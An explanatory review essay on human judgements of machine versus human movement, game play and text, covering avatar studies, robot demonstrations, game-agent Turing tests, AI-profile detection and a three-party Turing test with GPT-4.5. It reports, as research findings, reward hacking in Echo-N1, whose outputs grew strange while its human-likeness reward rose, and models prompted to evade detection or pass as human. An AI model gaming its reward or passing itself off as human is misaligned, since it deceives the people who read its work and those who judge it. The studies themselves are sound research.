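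A third experiment therefore removed the sound. In it, 164 people saw captured and synthetic versions side by side on one of three avatars and judged which looked more natural and by how much. The preference for captured movement was again stronger on the Gaussian avatar than on the stick figure. It was also stronger on the textured body model than on the stick figure, but did not differ reliably between the textured model and the Gaussian avatar. There is therefore stronger evidence for choosing a full body over a stick figure than for choosing one of these full bodies over the other.

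### What the display does to a ranking

Ratings from studies with different avatars are a poor basis for ranking gesture generators. If one team tests its generator on a stick figure and another tests an equally good one on a Gaussian avatar, the first team is likely to report a smaller gap from human movement. A reader who compares the two papers may then wrongly conclude that the first team's generator is better.

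Using a single stick figure for every system would make the comparison fairer but could make it too insensitive. Suppose two generators differ by 0.3 standard deviations on the Gaussian avatar, and the stick figure shrinks this gap by a factor of three, as it does the human-likeness gap in the table. With separate groups of raters for each generator and the conventional 5% threshold, a study would need about 175 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference on the Gaussian avatar, and about 1,570 per group on the stick figure. A smaller study might report a tie mostly because of the display. BioMotion Arena's dot figures may have the same weakness when two language models are close in quality, although Du and colleagues did not test dots.

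A simple figure might hide some faults more than others. Stiff fingers might be hard to see on a stick figure while a lurching torso remained obvious, so two systems with these faults could swap ranks when the avatar changed. If the figure instead shrank every difference equally, the systems would keep their order and a larger sample would recover it. Du and colleagues pooled the results of their three generators, so their data cannot show whether the order changes with the avatar.

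They recommend comparing systems on a realistic reconstructed avatar with a blurred face, though their evidence for the realistic avatar comes from one male figure and three monologues. They recommend simpler characters for products whose movement is still unreliable, because synthetic gestures were harder to understand on the Gaussian avatar than on several plainer bodies. A developer may therefore need to test movement on a detailed avatar to find faults, and again on the character that users will see.

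### A suspected person and a hidden operator

Two public demonstrations show people making opposite mistakes about humanoid robots. On 5 November 2025, the Chinese carmaker XPeng presented its robot IRON in Guangzhou. The robot walked so naturally that some viewers thought there was a woman inside. According to KrASIA's *Was there a person inside Xpeng’s robot?*, some claimed to see the outline of a human ear and the contour of an undergarment beneath the covering on its back. The movement may have led them to look for a person and to interpret ambiguous shapes as signs of one, much as a human label affected what Stanley's viewers saw in the most scrambled dots.

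City News Service's *Too Human to Be a Robot* recounts that XPeng's chief executive, He Xiaopeng, released a video of the robot's internal parts the next morning. The company then cut open the covering of the robot's leg on stage. New Atlas (2025) quotes He Xiaopeng calling this a "rather forced last-resort solution". Gordon (2025), reporting for Fortune, also describes the cutting as an answer to rumours on social media. The exposed machinery proved that nobody was inside the robot, but it couldn't show whether software or a remote operator was directing the walk.

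At Tesla's "We, Robot" event near Los Angeles in October 2024, guests talked to Optimus robots, ordered drinks from them and played rock, paper, scissors. Bloomberg's *Tesla Optimus Bots Were Remotely Operated at Cybercab Event* (2024) reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that employees elsewhere had overseen many of these interactions. The robots used AI to walk without outside control. Quiroz-Gutierrez writes in *Tesla promotes Optimus as its next big breakthrough* (2025) that Tesla had not advertised the human control.

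Some people could tell that humans were controlling the robots. One robot told a guest, "Today, I'm assisted by a human; I'm not yet fully autonomous." TechSpot quotes someone who found it easy to tell with some of the robots, though the ones at the bar seemed much more robotic to him. But Entrepreneur's *‘Not Yet Fully Autonomous’* (2024) reproduces a post by a commentator who realised only when he watched others' videos afterwards.

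Viewers mistook IRON for a person, while in the Optimus case some people took human behaviour for a machine's. We can't tell how common either mistake was, because the evidence consists of posts and press reports, and people with a surprising theory are more likely to post. If Bloomberg's sources are right, software controlled Optimus's walking but an employee supplied its conversation, so neither "machine" nor "person" was the correct answer for the whole robot. A guest who gave it one overall mark would have combined the two.

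People may also have become more suspicious of Optimus since then. At a Tesla event in Miami in December 2025, one of the robots knocked over water bottles, raised both hands towards its head and fell backwards. The cause is unknown, but Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that some people online thought an operator had been taking off a virtual-reality headset, and that the incident stood out because Tesla had used human-controlled robots before.

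## Telling players from AI agents in a video game

In a video game, a person or a program can control the same character, so viewers can judge which it is only from the character's behaviour. In *Navigates Like Me*, Milani, Juliani and colleagues (2023) tested whether people could tell a human player from an AI agent by comparing videos of each running from one place to another. Judges usually identified the human when the other video showed one of two ordinary agents. When it showed a third agent, which the team had built to avoid the faults of the first two, they did no better than guessing.

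### The Human Navigation Turing Test

The method comes from *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)* by Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues (2021). A judge watches two videos side by side and says which is more likely to show a human player. The videos come from a combat game with the fighting switched off, and each shows a character running across a large map to one of 16 goals. Human players stood still while they stopped the recording by hand, so the team cut the last one to three seconds from their videos. Otherwise, judges could have learned to look for the pause.

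The other videos showed two AI agents. The "symbolic" agent received a few numbers, such as its position and the direction and distance of the goal. The "hybrid" agent also received a coarse image showing how far away things were. Both learned by reinforcement learning, earning reward for approaching and reaching the goal and losing some for every step and for falling off the map. The reward did not depend on how their running looked.

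Devlin and colleagues recruited 60 judges from internal mailing lists and split them into two groups. One group identified the human in 84% of comparisons with the hybrid agent, and the other in 77% of comparisons with the symbolic agent. For each pair that included a human, a majority of judges chose correctly.

Both groups also saw four pairs in which the two agents appeared together. The group that had been comparing people with the hybrid agent judged the hybrid more human 78% of the time, compared with 62% for the other group. The team had matched the agents' videos across the groups, so it suspects that the other videos in the test influenced the judges. Lavan and colleagues found a similar effect with voices, which sounded more human when heard among obvious fakes.

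### Building an agent that looks human

Milani and colleagues watched recordings of the two agents and saw them swing the camera wildly or turn suddenly, often run into walls, and sometimes move more slowly than expected. The team then modified the hybrid agent in two ways.

The first was reward shaping, which means adding terms to the reward to encourage or discourage particular behaviour. The new agent lost reward in three situations:

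- when the camera angle changed by more than a set amount
- when it hit a wall, which cost 0.05 points
- when it covered less than a minimum distance in one step, which cost 0.01 points

Reaching the goal earned one point and every step already cost 0.01, so hitting a wall was as expensive as taking five extra steps.

The second change gave the agent finer control over its turns. The older agents could turn only 30, 45 or 90 degrees to either side, so they had to zigzag if the best direction lay between two of those angles. The new agent could choose from six angles on each side, the smallest being 18 degrees.

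The researchers decided for themselves what looked wrong and wrote penalties for it, without using any raters' verdicts in training. Judges saw the agent only afterwards. By the end of training, all three agents needed about 60 steps, or 12 seconds, to reach the goal, so a difference in skill is unlikely to explain why the reshaped agent was harder to spot.

### Accuracy, confidence and experience

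The team recruited new judges on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each judge saw six pairs of videos, with a human player in one video and the same agent in the other. Everyone in a group saw the same six pairs, and nobody learned the right answers. The table gives the results. Judges rated their uncertainty from 1 (extremely certain) to 5 (extremely uncertain).

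| Agent | Judges | Median accuracy | 95% interval for the median | Range of the middle half of judges | Median uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic | 50 | 0.83 | 0.67–1.00 | 0.67–1.00 | 2.17 |
| Hybrid | 50 | 0.83 | 0.83–1.00 | 0.67–1.00 | 1.92 |
| Reshaped | 92 | 0.50 | 0.50–0.50 | 0.33–0.67 | 2.17 |

A typical judge was right about five out of six pairs with either of the older agents, and about three out of six with the reshaped one.

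Judges who saw the reshaped agent did no better than chance, yet they were about as confident as those who saw the symbolic agent. Milani and colleagues think judges of the symbolic agent may have been less certain because its videos were short, averaging 8.3 seconds against 15.3 for the hybrid agent's. These comparisons between groups don't show whether individual judges felt surer when they were right. Still, a developer could not have used confidence to sort good verdicts from bad, because keeping only the most confident group would have removed the mostly correct verdicts on the symbolic agent along with the guesses about the reshaped one.

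Experience with games did not clearly help either. Familiarity with action games and with this particular game together explained only 1% to 6% of the variation in accuracy within each group, an amount that could easily be due to chance. Milani and colleagues suggest this is because everyone knows what walking and running look like, and they expect experience to matter more in the full game. A modest benefit could have gone unnoticed, because six answers give only a rough measure of each judge's ability.

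### The reasons judges gave

After each pair, judges explained their choice in writing. Milani and colleagues analysed 395 of these explanations from the hybrid and reshaped groups, sampling up to three per judge. Two of the researchers sorted them into categories, starting from a list in *How Humans Perceive Human-like Behavior in Video Game Navigation* by Zuniga, Milani and colleagues (2022). Both researchers sorted 99 of them and agreed well, averaging 0.78 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

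Judges most often mentioned how smoothly the character moved, how purposefully it headed for a goal and how well it responded to its surroundings. They usually said the character they thought a human was controlling had more of these qualities than the other. Some gave only a feeling or compared the character's movement with how they play themselves.

Judges gave much the same mix of reasons for both agents. They seem to have looked for the same signs whether or not these distinguished the player from the program. As Milani and colleagues point out, looking for the jerkier character to identify the AI makes sense only if nobody has designed the AI to be less jerky than a person.

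The team then compared judges who got at least five of the six pairs right with the rest. Both groups mentioned smooth movement about equally often, but the accurate judges more often took it as a sign that a character was human, while the less accurate ones more often took it as a sign of a machine, apparently because they expected an AI to move perfectly.

Discover's *In Artificial Intelligence Competition, Two Bots Pass for Human* (2012) describes the BotPrize, a contest in which players in a shooting game labelled each character they met as human or bot. They took two of the bots for human more than half the time, and researchers credited this to the bots' deliberately imperfect play. The bots' programmers exploited the belief that machines play too well. People also believe that machines move clumsily, and designers can take advantage of that too, as Milani and colleagues did by correcting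 movement that looked too clumsy.

### How a cue stops working

The same belief can make a judge look skilled in one test and useless in the next. To see why, suppose judges go by smoothness alone, and nine in ten take it as a sign of a person while one in ten take it as a sign of a machine. The table shows how often they would be right as the agent becomes smoother.

| Pairs in which the human moves more smoothly | Accuracy if smooth means "human" | Accuracy if smooth means "machine" | All judges together |
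|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 10% | 82% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 10% | 90% | 18% |

The first row resembles the results for the older agents, and the second resembles the result for the reshaped agent. No judge has changed her mind between the two rows, but the designer has changed the cue's validity. Adding more judges would not help in the second row, because nobody is using a cue that works. In the third row, the designer has overcorrected and made the agent move more smoothly than most people, so most judges take it for the player.

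Judges who were highly accurate in this experiment may therefore have been partly lucky, because their beliefs about AI happened to fit the agent they were judging. Milani and colleagues similarly suggest that some judges had better intuitions because these matched the agents' actual abilities.

The evidence for this account can't show which cue stopped working, because the team changed the camera, collisions, speed and turning angles together. The comparison between accurate and inaccurate judges also mixes people who watched different agents. Most of the less accurate judges had watched the reshaped agent, since at least three-quarters of that group had fewer than five right answers, compared with at most half of the hybrid group. The similar mix of reasons for both agents makes this less worrying, but comparing accurate and inaccurate judges within each group would have been a better test.

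### What a pass means

Milani and colleagues count an agent as passing if the 95% interval for judges' median accuracy includes 50%. This rule treats a failure to detect a difference as evidence that there is none, even though small studies often miss real differences. Suppose judges can spot an agent 60% of the time. With 10 judges and six pairs each, the interval for average accuracy would run from about 48% to 72%, and the agent would pass. With 92 judges, it would run from about 56% to 64%, and the same agent would fail. The rule also fails any agent that judges reliably mistake for the human, because the interval would then fall below 50%.

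The interval of 0.50 to 0.50 for the reshaped agent is less informative than it looks, because it describes the median and a judge's score can take only seven values, from none right to six. If judges all had the same chance of being right on each pair, the median would tend to stay at three out of six for any accuracy between about 42% and 58%. When the team repeatedly drew samples of 50 from the 92 judges, the average interval ran from 0.44 to 0.63. A firmer test would be to set a margin in advance, such as 45% to 55%, and check whether the interval for average accuracy falls entirely inside it.

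A score of three out of six can also hide large differences between videos. If judges easily recognised the human in three pairs and mistook the agent for the human in the other three, the median would still be 0.50. The children's results for objects and faces largely cancelled out in a similar way when researchers pooled them. A study would need many more recordings, and results for each pair, to show that the agent usually passes.

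The human videos also came from only three players. The team drew them from a set of 40 test videos that Devlin and colleagues had released. It used different human videos for each agent, because both videos in a pair had to show a run to the same goal, so part of the difference between agents could come from the human players. That is unlikely to explain the whole fall from five right answers to three. There is therefore good evidence that the reshaped agent was harder to spot, but much weaker evidence that people cannot tell it from a player.

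### Two readings of the question

Milani and colleagues reworded the original test to ask, "Which video navigates more like a human would in the real world?" They asked about realistic movement rather than whether a person or an AI was playing because they wanted to build convincing characters without deceiving players about who controls them.

They nevertheless scored an answer as correct if the judge chose the human player's video. People don't always move realistically when they play games, so the human's video may not be the more realistic one. One judge objected that nobody would jump from such a height without being badly hurt. If the player had jumped and the agent had not, choosing the agent would have been a sensible answer to the question but would have been scored as a mistake. Walking into walls is also unrealistic, but it may be a good sign that a person is playing. Another judge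 thought a character was human because it bumped into a wall and recovered, as distracted players do.

Milani and colleagues checked 53 of the explanations to see which question the judges had answered. Eleven clearly referred to playing a game and two to moving in the real world. The other 40 could have meant either. The survey may have encouraged the first reading, since judges were asked about their experience with games and told to assume that the human was "a competent player" who knew the map. The team recommends asking both questions, so that the contrast makes each one clear.

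This ambiguity would also matter in training. Judges who reward realistic walking would discourage the sideways dodging that players use in combat, while judges who want a convincing player might encourage it. If a developer records both kinds of verdict as "more human", the reward model cannot separate them.

### Agents trained since then

Recent attempts to make agents seem human have mostly used recordings of people instead of raters' opinions. *Learning to Move Like Professional Counter-Strike Players* (2024) describes a bot that learned its movement from professional matches. A small group of judges ranked the bot afterwards.

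In *Learning Human-Like RL Agents through Trajectory Optimization with Action Quantization*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to control a simulated hand rather than play a video game. The hand had to open a door, hammer a nail, twirl a pen and move a ball. The team cut recordings of people doing these tasks into short sequences of movements and reduced them to a limited set of typical ones. The agent then learned by reinforcement learning which sequence to use next, so it could pursue the reward only with movements resembling those in the recordings.

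Nineteen judges compared these agents with people. The best agent passed for the human in 39% of comparisons, against 24% for the same learning algorithm without the restriction. Each judge saw each agent once per task, giving 76 comparisons per agent and an uncertainty of about 11 points either way. In a separate ranking test, the best agent won 71% of its contests and the human recordings won 74%. Both figures include easy wins over clumsier agents, so they make the agent seem closer to parity with people than it is.

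The restriction also lowered task completion, from 68% for the unrestricted agent to 52% for the best human-like one. On the door task, the unrestricted agent succeeded 96% of the time by pressing the handle with the back of its hand, which judges described as glitching and rude. They were right that it didn't look human, but it would probably have been good enough for someone who only needed the door open.

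About six months later, *Enhancing Human-Likeness in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Hierarchical Macro Action Quantization* by Luqman, Nizamani and colleagues (2026) refined the method by grouping the movements at two levels of detail. Its best agent passed for human in 43% of comparisons made by 22 judges and completed 61% of its tasks. The judges again tested the finished agents without contributing to their training.

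People who play with an agent may look for different signs than people who watch one. In *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games* (2026), 15 people played against three kinds of agent. Nine of them chose an agent that combined a language model with reinforcement learning as the most human-like, citing its varied tactics and how it adapted to their play. However, none of the agents scored above the neutral point for human-likeness. The agent they chose also won more often than the others, so seeming human is hard to separate from playing well, whereas Milani and colleagues kept skill roughly equal.

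*The Many Challenges of Human-Like Agents in Virtual Game Environments* (2025) describes some version of the Turing test as the most common way to assess human-like game agents. Rautureau (2026), in *Human-Like Game-Playing Agents Beyond Behavioural Alignment*, objects that this approach narrows the idea of human play and neglects its social and interactive side.

Published examples of game agents trained directly on people's judgements of human-likeness are hard to find. The public dataset *BEDD* (2023) contains 3,049 comparisons of players in the building game Minecraft. The 65 paid workers who made them answered questions that included which player was more human-like. A developer could fit a reward model to those answers. *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models* (2024) describes a game agent trained on preferences, but these were generated by a program rather than by people. According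 to the paper, feedback from real people may introduce errors.

Milani and colleagues go further and suggest giving each player characters that match the player's own idea of human movement. Someone who thinks people move smoothly would get characters that move smoothly. This would suit a game, where the player is meant to enjoy the illusion, but it would also build the player's beliefs about machines into the agent, whether or not those beliefs are true.

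Devlin and colleagues considered using a program as the judge, since asking people after every round of training is slow and expensive. They trained several classifiers on videos they knew to show either a person or an agent. The best classifier was correct on 85% of new videos, but all of them agreed poorly with people about which of two agents seemed more human. Developers need that comparison to improve an agent gradually. The team also advised against using the classifiers as a reward, because an agent could learn to exploit the weaknesses of a fixed classifier. Something similar happened in *Echo-N1* (2025), where a language model earned reward when another model judged its writing to be human. Its reward kept rising while its sentences became increasingly strange.

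## Written self-descriptions that seemed more human than human ones

Judges of game characters kept relying on smooth movement after a designer had made it useless as a cue, and readers have similar trouble with text. For *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023) ran six experiments in which 4,600 people read 7,600 short profiles and judged which ones an AI system had written. In the three main experiments, participants were right 50% to 52% of the time, but they tended to suspect the same profiles. The researchers used the participants' judgements to select AI profiles likely to seem human. New participants called these human more often than profiles written by people.

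### Profiles for lodging, dating and work

The team collected real self-descriptions from Airbnb hosts, users of the dating site OkCupid and freelancers on the hiring site Guru.com. It then fine-tuned a language model on each collection, training it further on those texts until it wrote in the same style. A version of GPT-2 generated the new Airbnb profiles, and a version of GPT-3 generated the others.

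Each participant in the main experiments read 12 or 16 profiles, some real and some generated, and rated each on a five-point scale from "definitely AI-generated" to "definitely human-written". Jakesch and colleagues counted the two ratings on the human side as "human" and the other three, including "not sure", as AI. By that count, participants called 53.8% of all profiles human.

Participants judged 52.2% of the Airbnb profiles correctly. In the dating experiment, the team promised half of the participants an extra $3 for getting at least nine of 12 answers right, and this group was right 51.6% of the time. In the freelancing experiment, half of the participants were told after each answer whether it was correct, and they were right 51.2% of the time. Neither group did better than the participants without the bonus or the feedback. Participants who spent longer on a profile were no more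 accurate.

### Agreement without accuracy

If the participants had been guessing, they would have agreed with each other only by chance. Jakesch and colleagues measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.07, which is small but clearly above zero, so two judges gave the same verdict on just under 54% of profiles, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

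That is still more agreement than the judges could have reached just by recognising who wrote the profiles. If that ability were all they had in common, they would have to be right about 63% of the time to produce a kappa of 0.07. Judges who are right 52% of the time would produce a kappa below 0.002. Nearly all of the agreement must therefore come from shared impressions that, taken together, had little to do with whether a person or a machine wrote the profile.

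### The cues judges used and what they were worth

Halfway through, participants explained one of their judgments in their own words. They often took details about family and life experience, warmth, and the use of "I" and "we" as signs of a human writer. Some attributed grammatical errors to a poor AI, others to a careless human.

People are often wrong about why they decided something, so the team also looked for cues in the texts. It measured about 180 features of each profile and kept the 15 most useful. A computer could count most of them, such as contractions and words about family. For the others, 1,300 crowdworkers marked profiles that seemed nonsensical, repetitive or ungrammatical.

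The team then ran two regressions, one to predict which profiles judges suspected came from a machine and one to predict which actually did. The table gives some of the odds ratios. A value above 1 means the feature was associated with AI, and a value below 1 means it was associated with a person.

| Feature of the profile | Link with being judged AI | Link with being AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical content | 1.11 | 1.23 |
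| Repetitive content | 1.08 | 1.47 |
| Grammatical problems | 1.05 | 0.85 |
| Rare word pairs | 1.04 | 0.67 |
| Long words | 1.03 | 0.78 |
| Contractions | 0.95 | 1.13 |
| First-person pronouns | 0.93 | 0.99 (no clear link) |
| Family words | 0.91 | 1.01 (no clear link) |

Judges correctly took nonsense and repetition as signs of a generated profile, though they gave repetition much too little weight. They interpreted the next four features as signs of the wrong source. Rare word pairs were the strongest sign of a human writer in the analysis, but judges found them slightly suspicious. Contractions made a profile seem human but were more common in generated profiles.

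First-person pronouns and family words made a profile seem human but had no detectable link to whether a person or a model wrote it. Fine-tuning probably explains this, since a model trained on profiles by thousands of hosts who mention their spouses will mention spouses about as often as they do. Rare word pairs were harder to imitate, probably because language models tend to choose likely sequences of words.

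These regressions show which features were correlated with suspicion, but not whether they caused it. A profile about someone's children may also be warmer and more specific than average, and judges may have been responding to those qualities.

### Noticing a fault without drawing the conclusion

The crowdworkers who marked faults in the profiles did not have to say who had written them. They found 13.6% of the AI profiles nonsensical and 12.7% repetitive, compared with 9.6% and 7.1% of the human ones. Jakesch and colleagues used these reports in a simple rule that classified a profile as AI if at least one in three of its readers found it nonsensical or repetitive. Only two or three crowdworkers read each profile, so one such report was enough.

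This rule identified the source correctly 58.8% of the time, compared with 51.7% for people who judged the source directly. Readers evidently noticed useful signs in the text, but when asked about its source, they also relied on their theories about how machines write, and those theories cancelled out most of the benefit.

The rule has an advantage because it combines the reports of two or three people, but this explains little of the gap. Three independent judges who were each right 51.7% of the time would reach only about 52.5% by majority vote. The rule may also look slightly better than it is, because the team built it from two features that differed between the human and AI profiles in this same set. Even so, the result suggests asking raters about specific features instead of asking whether a person or a machine wrote the profile.

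### Choosing profiles for perceived humanness

The last three experiments tested whether a machine could exploit these mistakes. They worked as follows:

1. The team trained programs to predict whether a judge in the main experiments would suspect a profile. One used the selected features, and another was a small language model that learned its own patterns from the text. On new profiles, they predicted the verdicts correctly 57.6% and 58.1% of the time.
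2. The same generators as before wrote a large number of new profiles.
3. The programs scored these profiles for how human they would seem. The team kept the top 20% and drew 100 of them at random for each of the three settings.
4. New judges rated the chosen profiles alongside 100 ordinary AI profiles and 100 human ones.

Judges called 65.7% of the chosen profiles human, compared with 51.6% of the ordinary AI profiles and 51.7% of the human ones. In the freelancing experiment, judges called 71% of the chosen profiles human. In signal detection terms, the overall figures give a d′ of about −0.36 between human and chosen profiles. The d′ for ordinary viewers of synthetic faces was also below zero.

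The programs had this effect even though their accuracy was only 58%. The judges disagreed so much that nothing could have predicted their individual verdicts well. Suppose each profile has its own chance of being called human, and these chances follow a bell curve. A kappa of 0.07 then implies a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points. Even a program given every profile's exact chance would predict only about 61% of single verdicts correctly. But keeping the 20% of profiles with the highest chances would raise the share called human by about 18 points. The team's programs raised it by 14, so they had learned most of what the judges had in common.

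Examples in the paper's supplement suggest what this kind of selection might favour. An ordinary AI profile for the freelancing site lists an engineer's qualifications and 30 years of work on computer networks. One of the chosen profiles begins, "I am a mother of three and a grandmother of two." It also mentions a love of storytelling and a talent for multitasking, but no particular trade. A client would learn more from the engineer's profile. Two examples can't show that chosen profiles were generally less useful, and Jakesch and colleagues did not ask judges which profiles were better.

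### How this differs from training on feedback

The experiment illustrates on a small scale what can happen when a developer optimises a system against biased feedback. The prediction program corresponds to the reward model in RLHF. Judges associated family stories with people, so a program that predicted their verdicts well would tend to give such stories high scores.

The team only filtered the generator's output, whereas in RLHF the scores change the generator itself. Keeping one profile in five can make any type of profile at most five times as common, so a type that the generator almost never produced would remain rare. Training has no such limit, as the increasingly strange sentences in *Echo-N1* showed. The *Echo-N1* team concluded that it needed to train its own model to judge whether writing was human.

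The judges' task also differed from that of raters in RLHF, who usually say which answer is better. These judges said whether a person had written the text. Their mistakes about origin would affect an ordinary chatbot only if seeming human also made an answer seem better. The experiment shows that even when judges agree only weakly and a small program learns their shared judgments imperfectly, one round of mild selection can make machine text seem more human than human text.

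### Readers who can recognise AI text

Both generators are older than ChatGPT, so an accuracy of 50% to 52% is weak evidence of how well people recognise AI text now. The models had also learned to imitate real profiles from the same websites, whereas the AI text people usually read comes from general-purpose assistants, which have their own writing styles.

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, found readers who could recognise those habits. They gave people English non-fiction articles from American publications, mixed with AI articles on the same topics. Four people who had little experience with language models, or didn't use them for writing, recognised 57% of the AI articles but also suspected 52% of the human ones, a d′ of about 0.13. Five "experts", who often used language models for writing and editing, recognised 93% of the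 AI articles and suspected 4% of the human ones, a d′ of about 3.2. The non-experts were nearly as confident as the experts, with an average of 4.0 out of 5 against 4.4.

The paper's title overstates the role of frequent use, because the team selected the experts partly by their scores. One of them had stood out in a pilot study. The team then tested ten more people with similar backgrounds, first on five articles that had fooled most of the pilot group. Five people passed, and four of those scored at least 90% on the full set of 60. The first test was unusually hard, so the people who failed it may still have been good at the task. But the experts' results on the first 60 articles overstate their accuracy, because the team also used those articles to select them.

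The next 240 articles are a fairer test. They came in four batches of 60. Humans wrote half of each batch, and the AI half was generated in a different way each time. For the last batch, the team asked the experts which clues they looked for, compiled these into a guide and told OpenAI's o1-pro to write articles that would fool a reader using the guide. The table shows the percentage of AI articles that each expert recognised.

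| Expert | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-pro | o1-pro, avoiding the clues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 90 |
| 2 | 97 | 80 | 87 | 90 | 87 |
| 3 | 87 | 100 | 93 | 17 | 0 |
| 4 | 90 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 93 | 93 | 93 | 93 | 93 |
| Majority vote | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 100 |

The experts' majority vote was wrong about only one of the 300 articles. Voting worked because the experts relied on different clues and so tended to make different mistakes. One noticed that the AI often named people Emily or Sarah, another looked at whether quotations sounded natural, and a third looked at how the article flowed.

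Other studies also find high accuracy among people who know AI text well. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language-model researchers and practitioners in their native languages, covering nine languages, and reported an average accuracy of 87.6%. Most of them saw a human text and a machine text side by side, which is easier than judging one text alone. Accuracy was still close to 50% for tweets in Arabic dialects and for Vietnamese Wikipedia articles. In *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?* (2026), one informed reader judged 120 introductions to research papers, half of them written by Claude, and got 108 right.

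Knowing a subject well is not enough to reliably tell AI writing from human writing. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, includes a study in which 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI-written academic passages and 64% of human ones. Their sensitivity (d′) was about 0.5, far below that of Russell and colleagues' experts.

Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, conclude from 2,318 judgements of news texts that people cannot tell whether a machine or a person wrote them. Their evidence is weak, because about 98% of the texts came from machines, which leaves roughly 46 judgements of human writing. The paper also reports that 1,054 participants each judged at least five texts, which conflicts with the total because it would require more than 5,000 judgements. The machine texts also came from older models, the newest being GPT-4o.

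Text from current models still contains valid cues that a machine wrote it, at least for a program. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, asked language models to judge whether a person or an AI had written a text. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon recognised 97% of the entirely AI-generated texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones. It did less well when a model had only rewritten or polished a person's work. These results don't show that people can see the same cues.

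### Whether experience corrects the mistakes

The non-experts in Russell and colleagues' study made some of the same mistakes as the earlier judges. They took any fancy word as a sign of AI and expected people to write more grammatically than machines. The experts knew that people make more grammatical errors, and they looked for particular words that AI overuses, such as "testament" and "crucial", instead of distrusting unusual words in general. They seemed to have replaced flawed cues with valid ones, but the study can't show whether they learned this from using AI or were good readers to begin with.

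In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) tested whether feedback helps people learn to tell AI writing from human writing. They showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of short passages, one by a person and one by GPT-4o, and told a randomly chosen half the right answer after each pair. This half was right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for the others, and improved as the experiment went on.

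Participants tended to assume that the more readable passage was the human one, although they found the AI passage easier to read in about 70% of pairs. Feedback weakened this tendency. Without feedback, the odds of a correct answer were about eight times as high when participants found the human passage more readable as when they found the AI passage more readable. With feedback, the odds were still more than three times as high. Feedback also corrected overconfidence. Without it, participants who were most certain of an answer were right less than half the time.

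It is unclear why feedback helped these readers but not the ones who judged freelancers' profiles. Milička and colleagues' participants compared two passages at a time, and GPT-4o may have had a more consistent style to learn. Jakesch and colleagues' participants judged only 12 profiles, and even the rule based on nonsense and repetition was right less than 59% of the time, so they had little to learn from.

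People who often used AI did no better in the Czech experiment than people who rarely did. For learning to recognise AI writing, using AI may be less useful than finding out which texts it wrote, as an editor who works on AI drafts does all day. Most readers seldom find out whether AI wrote a text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of Amazon reviews that accuse books of being machine-written, does not establish whether the reviewers are right.

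What people learn can also go out of date. Expert 3 took contractions, slang and words such as "just" and "actually" as signs of a human writer, and so recognised all of Claude's articles but almost none of o1-pro's. Contractions had misled Jakesch and colleagues' judges in the same way. Expert 2 did worst on Claude's articles, apparently from knowing ChatGPT's overused words but not Claude's. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), two raters largely agreed about which survey answers came from a language model, and the paper suggests that they succeeded mainly because the respondents made little effort to hide their use of one.

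Jakesch and colleagues suggest that AI systems could write in a recognisable "AI accent" and avoid features that people wrongly associate with humans, such as informal speech. Readers' intuitions would then be right more often without training readers. This would depend on developers adopting the accent and on users not asking the system to drop it. It would also conflict with training the system on feedback from people who prefer text that sounds human.

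## A chatbot chosen as the human in live conversation

A judge in a Turing test can question the writer, unlike someone reading a written profile. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) had judges exchange messages with a person and a machine at the same time and then say which was the person. Judges chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time when it was instructed to write like an introverted young person who knows internet culture.

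### Five minutes with two strangers

Jones and Bergen tested two groups. One was 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego, with an average age of 21, who took part for course credit. The other was 158 people, with an average age of 39, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the person being judged.

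In each round, the judge saw both conversations on a split screen and had up to five minutes. The machine's replies were delayed according to the length of the messages, so that instant answers would not reveal which one it was. The judge then chose which one she thought was human, rated her confidence and gave a reason, without learning whether she was right. The analysis covers 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages per game.

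The researchers preregistered their hypotheses, putting them on record before each study. They predicted that judges would do no better than chance against models given a persona, and planned to test whether judges would choose those models more often than the real people. They tested the students first, then the online workers as a replication. A first version of the paper appeared in March 2025, and the journal PNAS published it in May 2026 with an additional experiment.

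The table shows how often judges chose each machine as the human.

| System | Persona | Students | Online workers | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | yes | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | yes | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | no | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | no | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | no | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | no | 17% | 25% | 21% |

ELIZA is a 1960s program that picks out keywords and builds replies from them by fixed rules. Jones and Bergen included it to check that judges could recognise a weak machine, and the judges chose the person over ELIZA 77% of the time.

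This check matters because a model "passes" if judges do no better than chance, which could also happen if the judges were careless. LLaMa's pass among the students is also uncertain. They chose it as the human in 45% of only 108 games, which is compatible with a true rate of about 36% to 55%. At the low end, they would be able to recognise it as the machine nearly two-thirds of the time. GPT-4.5's result is firmer, since judges in both groups chose it as the human clearly more than half the time.

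Some accounts of the test treat Turing's prediction of 70% accuracy as the standard for passing, though *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this was not his criterion. By the 70% standard, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa would have passed overall even without the persona.

### What the persona instruction changed

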